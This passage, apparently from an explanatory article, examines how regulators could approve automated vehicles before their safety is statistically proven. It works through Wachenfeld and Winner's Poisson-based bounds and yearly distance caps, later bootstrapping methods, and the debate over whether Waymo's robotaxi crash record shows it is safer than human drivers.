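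UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) notes that virtual tools must meet credibility criteria. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft regulation also required manufacturers to demonstrate that their track and road tests were credible. This is a sensible addition to the Darmstadt grid, because a drive in real traffic is also weak evidence if the weather was always fine or the test driver took over before every difficult moment.

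The UN drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed tests with pass marks, as a co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, likewise found no single performance threshold. Much therefore depends on how strictly authorities examine the evidence.

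Sources differ on when the UN rules take effect. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives about a month after adoption. The two articles may be referring to different texts. The Global Technical Regulation does not become national law by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each signatory is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and may conclude that it cannot.

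## Releasing vehicles whose safety is not yet proven

An authority can approve a vehicle under these rules without statistical proof that it is as safe as human drivers. Wachenfeld and Winner think the first approvals will have to be made this way. They conclude, in what they call a "confession", that the first automated vehicles on sale will lack scientific proof of comparable safety, because feasible test drives are too short and nobody has shown that the substitutes for test driving save any effort.

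Wachenfeld and Winner therefore reverse the question and ask whether anyone can prove that the vehicle is worse than human drivers. They argue that if a conservative test finds no such proof, "one could take the chance and the risk" of introducing the vehicle in limited numbers. They call this a "brave introduction" in one heading and describe it as cautious in their conclusion.

### Different limits for users and for society

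Wachenfeld and Winner set separate goals for the people who use the vehicle and for everyone else. Users gain mobility, freedom or money, and they can decline to ride. They may therefore take a higher risk than when driving themselves, if they are informed of it. Other road users have no such choice. Society must not face a higher risk than in today's traffic, at least until it agrees that the vehicles bring a major additional benefit.

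Motorcycling shows that people already accept very different risks. According to figures in Wachenfeld's thesis, the death rate per kilometre in Germany in 2013 was about 15 times higher on a motorcycle than in a car.

### What a single accident can prove

Suppose that a test fleet has one fatal accident. The Poisson distribution then gives a lower and an upper limit for λ, the number of accidents to expect over the test distance. At 1% error, they follow from

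1 − e^(−λ) = 0.01, so λ = 0.01

(1 + λ) · e^(−λ) = 0.01, so λ = 6.64

The first line gives the probability of at least one accident, which is very unlikely if λ is below 0.01. The second gives the probability of at most one accident, which is very unlikely if λ is above 6.64. Dividing the test distance by each limit gives a best and a worst case for the vehicle's safety performance.

In Wachenfeld and Winner's basic example, the fleet covers 6.6 million km, one hundredth of the benchmark distance between fatal accidents on the autobahn. In the best case, the vehicle has one fatal accident per 660 million km, the same as human drivers. In the worst case, it has one per 994,000 km, a rate 664 times as high. This range alone would give a buyer little basis for a decision.

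After such a short test, failing to prove that a vehicle is worse than human drivers is also only weak evidence that it is safe. A vehicle with 69 times the fatal accident rate of human drivers has an even chance of completing 6.6 million km without a fatal accident. Wachenfeld and Winner's approach therefore needs a second safeguard for society.

### A cap on the distance driven

That safeguard is a limit on how far the new vehicles may drive in a year. Deaths on German motorways fell between 1992 and 2014, but annual totals varied around this trend with a standard deviation of about 48. Wachenfeld and Winner argue that an increase smaller than this could not be distinguished from the usual variation, so nobody could show that the vehicles had made the trend worse. They set the limit so that, even if the worst case is true, there is a 99% probability that the vehicles add no more than 48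 deaths.

This condition allows at most 34.2 expected deaths. At one fatal accident per 994,000 km, and counting one death per accident, the vehicles reach that number after 34 million km. The average German vehicle drives about 4,278 km a year on the motorway, so 7,947 cars would cover that distance in a year. Wachenfeld and Winner also calculate three variations.

| Example | Error probability | Test distance (million km) | Added deaths tolerated per year | Yearly cap (million km) | Cars |
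|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1% | 6.6 | 48 | 34 | 7,947 |
| Higher error probability | 5% | 6.6 | 48 | 53 | 12,384 |
| Fewer deaths tolerated | 1% | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 414 |
| Shorter test | 1% | 0.66 | 48 | 3.4 | 794 |

A manufacturer gains nothing by testing less, because a test one tenth as long reduces the cap to one tenth.

The cap can grow quickly once the cars are in use. If the 7,947 cars drive their 34 million km without another fatal accident, the record becomes one fatal accident in 40.6 million km. The worst case then improves to one per 6.1 million km, and the same formula allows about 209 million km in the second year, enough for nearly 49,000 cars.

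### Is an undetectable increase acceptable?

The goal is that society's risk does not rise, but the distance cap only keeps the increase too small to see in the annual total. In the basic example, the cap allows up to 48 deaths over 34 million km, a distance over which human drivers would have about 0.05 fatal accidents. Taken literally, the goal would permit almost no driving. To keep deaths at zero with 99% probability, the cap would have to fall to about 10,000 km a year, which two average cars would cover.

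The tolerated number of added deaths also depends on how much a country's annual deaths fluctuate, which has nothing to do with the vehicle. If they fluctuated twice as much, the country could accept twice as many added deaths. If ten manufacturers each received a separate cap, the worst case would be 342 expected deaths a year, compared with about 340 fatal accidents for all traffic on German motorways at the benchmark rate.

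The deaths could also be detected, even though they would be too few to notice in the national total. The police would know which crashes involved an automated car, and people would notice 48 fatal crashes in a fleet of 7,947.

This visibility is also the best protection against the worst case. Wachenfeld and Winner want the operator to be able to block the automated mode once accident monitoring proves the vehicle unacceptably unsafe, although they deliberately do not specify the design of the monitoring. In the basic example, a second fatal accident in the first year would prove at 1% error that the vehicle is worse than human drivers. Stopping the fleet at that point would keep the toll far below 48.

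By the same standard, however, some of their example vehicles should never go on sale. One fatal accident in 6.6 million km is just enough to classify a vehicle as worse than human drivers. At 5% error, the same accident proves that the vehicle is about five times worse, or about ten times worse in the shorter test. Users might accept that, but it is hard to reconcile with the goal for society.

Wachenfeld and Winner assume the accident in order to be conservative, but a vehicle as safe as human drivers has a 99% chance of completing 6.6 million km without a fatal accident. If it did, nobody could prove it less safe than human drivers, and the basic cap would rise to about 49 million km. The method does not depend on these badly chosen examples.

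The worst case is also unlikely for a carefully developed vehicle. We would expect about 2.6 deaths within the basic cap if the vehicle were 50 times worse than human drivers, and about 0.26 if it were five times worse. Wachenfeld and Winner's bounds leave out evidence from before the road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues note in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that such evidence can help substantially.

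Another defence is that delay also does harm. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security specialist Bruce Schneier presented two opposing views. A neurosurgeon had called the rapid spread of automated vehicles a public health imperative, comparing it to ending a medical trial early because the treatment works so well. A co-author of a forthcoming book countered that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. Schneier found both arguments compelling.

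The comparison with drugs supports a cautious introduction more than it supports either side. Researchers testing a drug for a deadly disease compare deaths among treated and untreated patients, much as Wachenfeld and Winner compare a fleet with the benchmark, so a death does not by itself end the trial. But unlike patients in a trial, pedestrians have not agreed to take part. The cars would also save few lives at the start. Over 34 million km, a car twice as safe as human drivers would prevent about 0.03 fatal accidents. In the first year, society mainly gains the evidence it needs to decide about wider use.

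### Adjusting the cap to the accident record

Wachenfeld's thesis develops the cap into a "usage strategy" that continually recalculates the limit from the distance driven and the accidents so far. It corrects two weaknesses of the 2017 examples. First, the limit applies to all automated vehicles together, so separate manufacturers' caps no longer add up to a higher total. Second, one of his proposed test distances is long enough that a single fatal accident would not prove the vehicle worse at a 5% error probability. That distance is about 30 million km with his slightly different benchmark of 592 million km.

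Wachenfeld considers several ways to set the number of accidents society tolerates. The simplest is to use the normal scatter, which is 39 fatal accidents a year in his data. A more generous way is to add the accidents human drivers would have had over the same distance. In another, he makes an allowance for people whose disabilities limit their mobility and compares the vehicle with an inexperienced young driver, whom he assumes to be five times worse than average.

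He simulated 108 combinations of vehicle safety, test distance and tolerated accidents over 30 years. The table shows how long it took to reach a conclusion about fatal accidents at 1% error, after a 30-million-km test and with 39 fatal accidents tolerated a year.

| True safety compared with human drivers | Verdict | Time after release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times worse | Worse | 0.29 years |
| 5 times worse | Worse | 0.46 years |
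| 1.34 times better | Better | 3.35 years |
| 10 times better | Better | 0.62 years |

The strategy exposes bad vehicles quickly. By the same formulas, a vehicle ten times worse than human drivers would be proven worse at its third fatal accident, and one five times worse at its fourth. Proving a small advantage takes far longer. A vehicle 1.34 times better than human drivers would have about 60 fatal accidents before the proof was complete, while human drivers would have about 80 over the same distance.

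For these times, Wachenfeld assumed that accidents occur at exactly the average rate and that the vehicles and traffic don't change. In reality, a dangerous vehicle could by chance go longer without an accident, and a software update could make the earlier record irrelevant.

The simulations also show that a stricter limit on fatal accidents delays proof of safety, so society cannot have both a negligible risk and a quick answer. If it tolerated only three fatal accidents a year, the vehicle that is 1.34 times better would still lack proof after 30 years. If it tolerated none, fewer than 2,000 vehicles would be on the road by then. In his summary, Wachenfeld says there is no avoiding the question of how much harm from automated driving is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

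Wachenfeld and Winner write that a vehicle that turns out to be less safe might still be appropriate for limited use, instead of being withdrawn, if other benefits outweigh the additional risk. This would allow the increase in risk that the goal for society rules out, unless society itself makes the decision.

In a later chapter, *Validation and Introduction of Automated Driving*, Winner, Wachenfeld and Junietz (2018) again stress data from vehicles in use. They expect this data and data from road tests to become very important for safety certification, and add that researchers have yet to determine how much field data the alternative methods need.

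In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London, ask instead how to keep the risk acceptable while a new system spreads. They use the system's safe operation so far to justify the next expansion. In an earlier version, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021), they aim for confidence that accidents are unlikely in the early phases of operation, a more modest goal than full proof of safety.

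An invented example shows how earlier evidence can help. Suppose that, after design checks, an assessor sees a 90% chance that a car is as safe as human drivers and a 10% chance that it is a hundred times worse. After 6.6 million km without a fatal accident, the chance that it is worse falls to 4%. Over the next 34 million km, the assessor should expect about 0.25 deaths, compared with 34 in Wachenfeld and Winner's worst case. If those kilometres also pass without a fatal accident, the chance that the car is worse falls to about 0.03%.

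A moderate danger is much harder to rule out. If there is initially a 10% chance that the car is five times worse, the same record reduces that chance only to 8%. The first year of safe operation would therefore justify a large expansion only if the developer already had good evidence against moderate dangers.

Strigini (2021) likewise warned in a talk that operational testing alone cannot give confidence in safety over a longer period of future operation. Wachenfeld and Winner's second-year cap of 209 million km is about five times the total distance driven until then, an increase that is possible only because their formula allows so many deaths.

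### Robotaxis and the dispute over fatal crashes

Gradual introduction is already widely applied to automated vehicles, according to Bishop and colleagues. The largest public record in the United States comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles (204 million km) without a human driver by January 2026. They had been involved in two fatal crashes, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either.

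Matthew Raifman, a traffic safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divides the miles by the deaths and finds a higher death rate than average American drivers have, at about 80 million miles per death. The calculation is correct, but the difference could easily be chance. At the average American rate, there is a 47% probability of two or more deaths in 127 million miles.

With two fatal crashes and 5% error for each limit, Wachenfeld and Winner's method gives a range for Waymo's true fatal crash rate of one per 20 million miles to one per 358 million miles. The rate could therefore be anywhere from about four times worse than the American average to more than four times better. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, told Zipper that the company had not yet driven enough miles to draw statistical conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

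Waymo has more data on less severe crashes. Victor claims more than a tenfold reduction in crashes that cause serious injury or death in the cities where the company operates. A difference of that size is unlikely to be due to chance, so the dispute is about whether the comparison is fair. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen an unbiased, transparent analysis. He also said that Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, unlike the average American driver. Other critics want to know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo responds that it publishes crash and location data and that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD has audited its remote assistance.

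Koopman adds that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers. Nobody inside an empty car can be hurt, so fewer injuries need not mean better driving. This objection matters much less for injuries to pedestrians and people in other cars. A fair comparison would therefore count harm inside and outside the vehicle separately, as Wachenfeld and Winner's two goals also require.

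Koopman estimates that a clear comparison of fatal crashes will take about 2 billion miles, or 25 times the average distance per death in the United States. If a car is 1.5 times as safe as human drivers, that distance gives an even chance of proving it safer at 5% error. By January 2026, Waymo had covered about 6% of this distance. Koopman also wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates, which would make the total take longer to reach.

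The introduction of automated vehicles can end long before anyone has statistical proof of how safe they are. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi then dragged the victim, who survived, about 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had been less than truthful about the incident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. This crash and Cruise's handling of it damaged the company more than any accident count did.

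Vehicles proven safer per mile could still increase total road deaths if they led to much more driving. Zipper expects robotaxis to increase the total distance driven because people find them pleasant to use. If they halved the death rate per mile but more than doubled the miles driven, more people would die. Wachenfeld raises the same possibility, especially for cars that drive empty, as a reason to consider keeping a limit on distance even after a vehicle has proved safer than human drivers.
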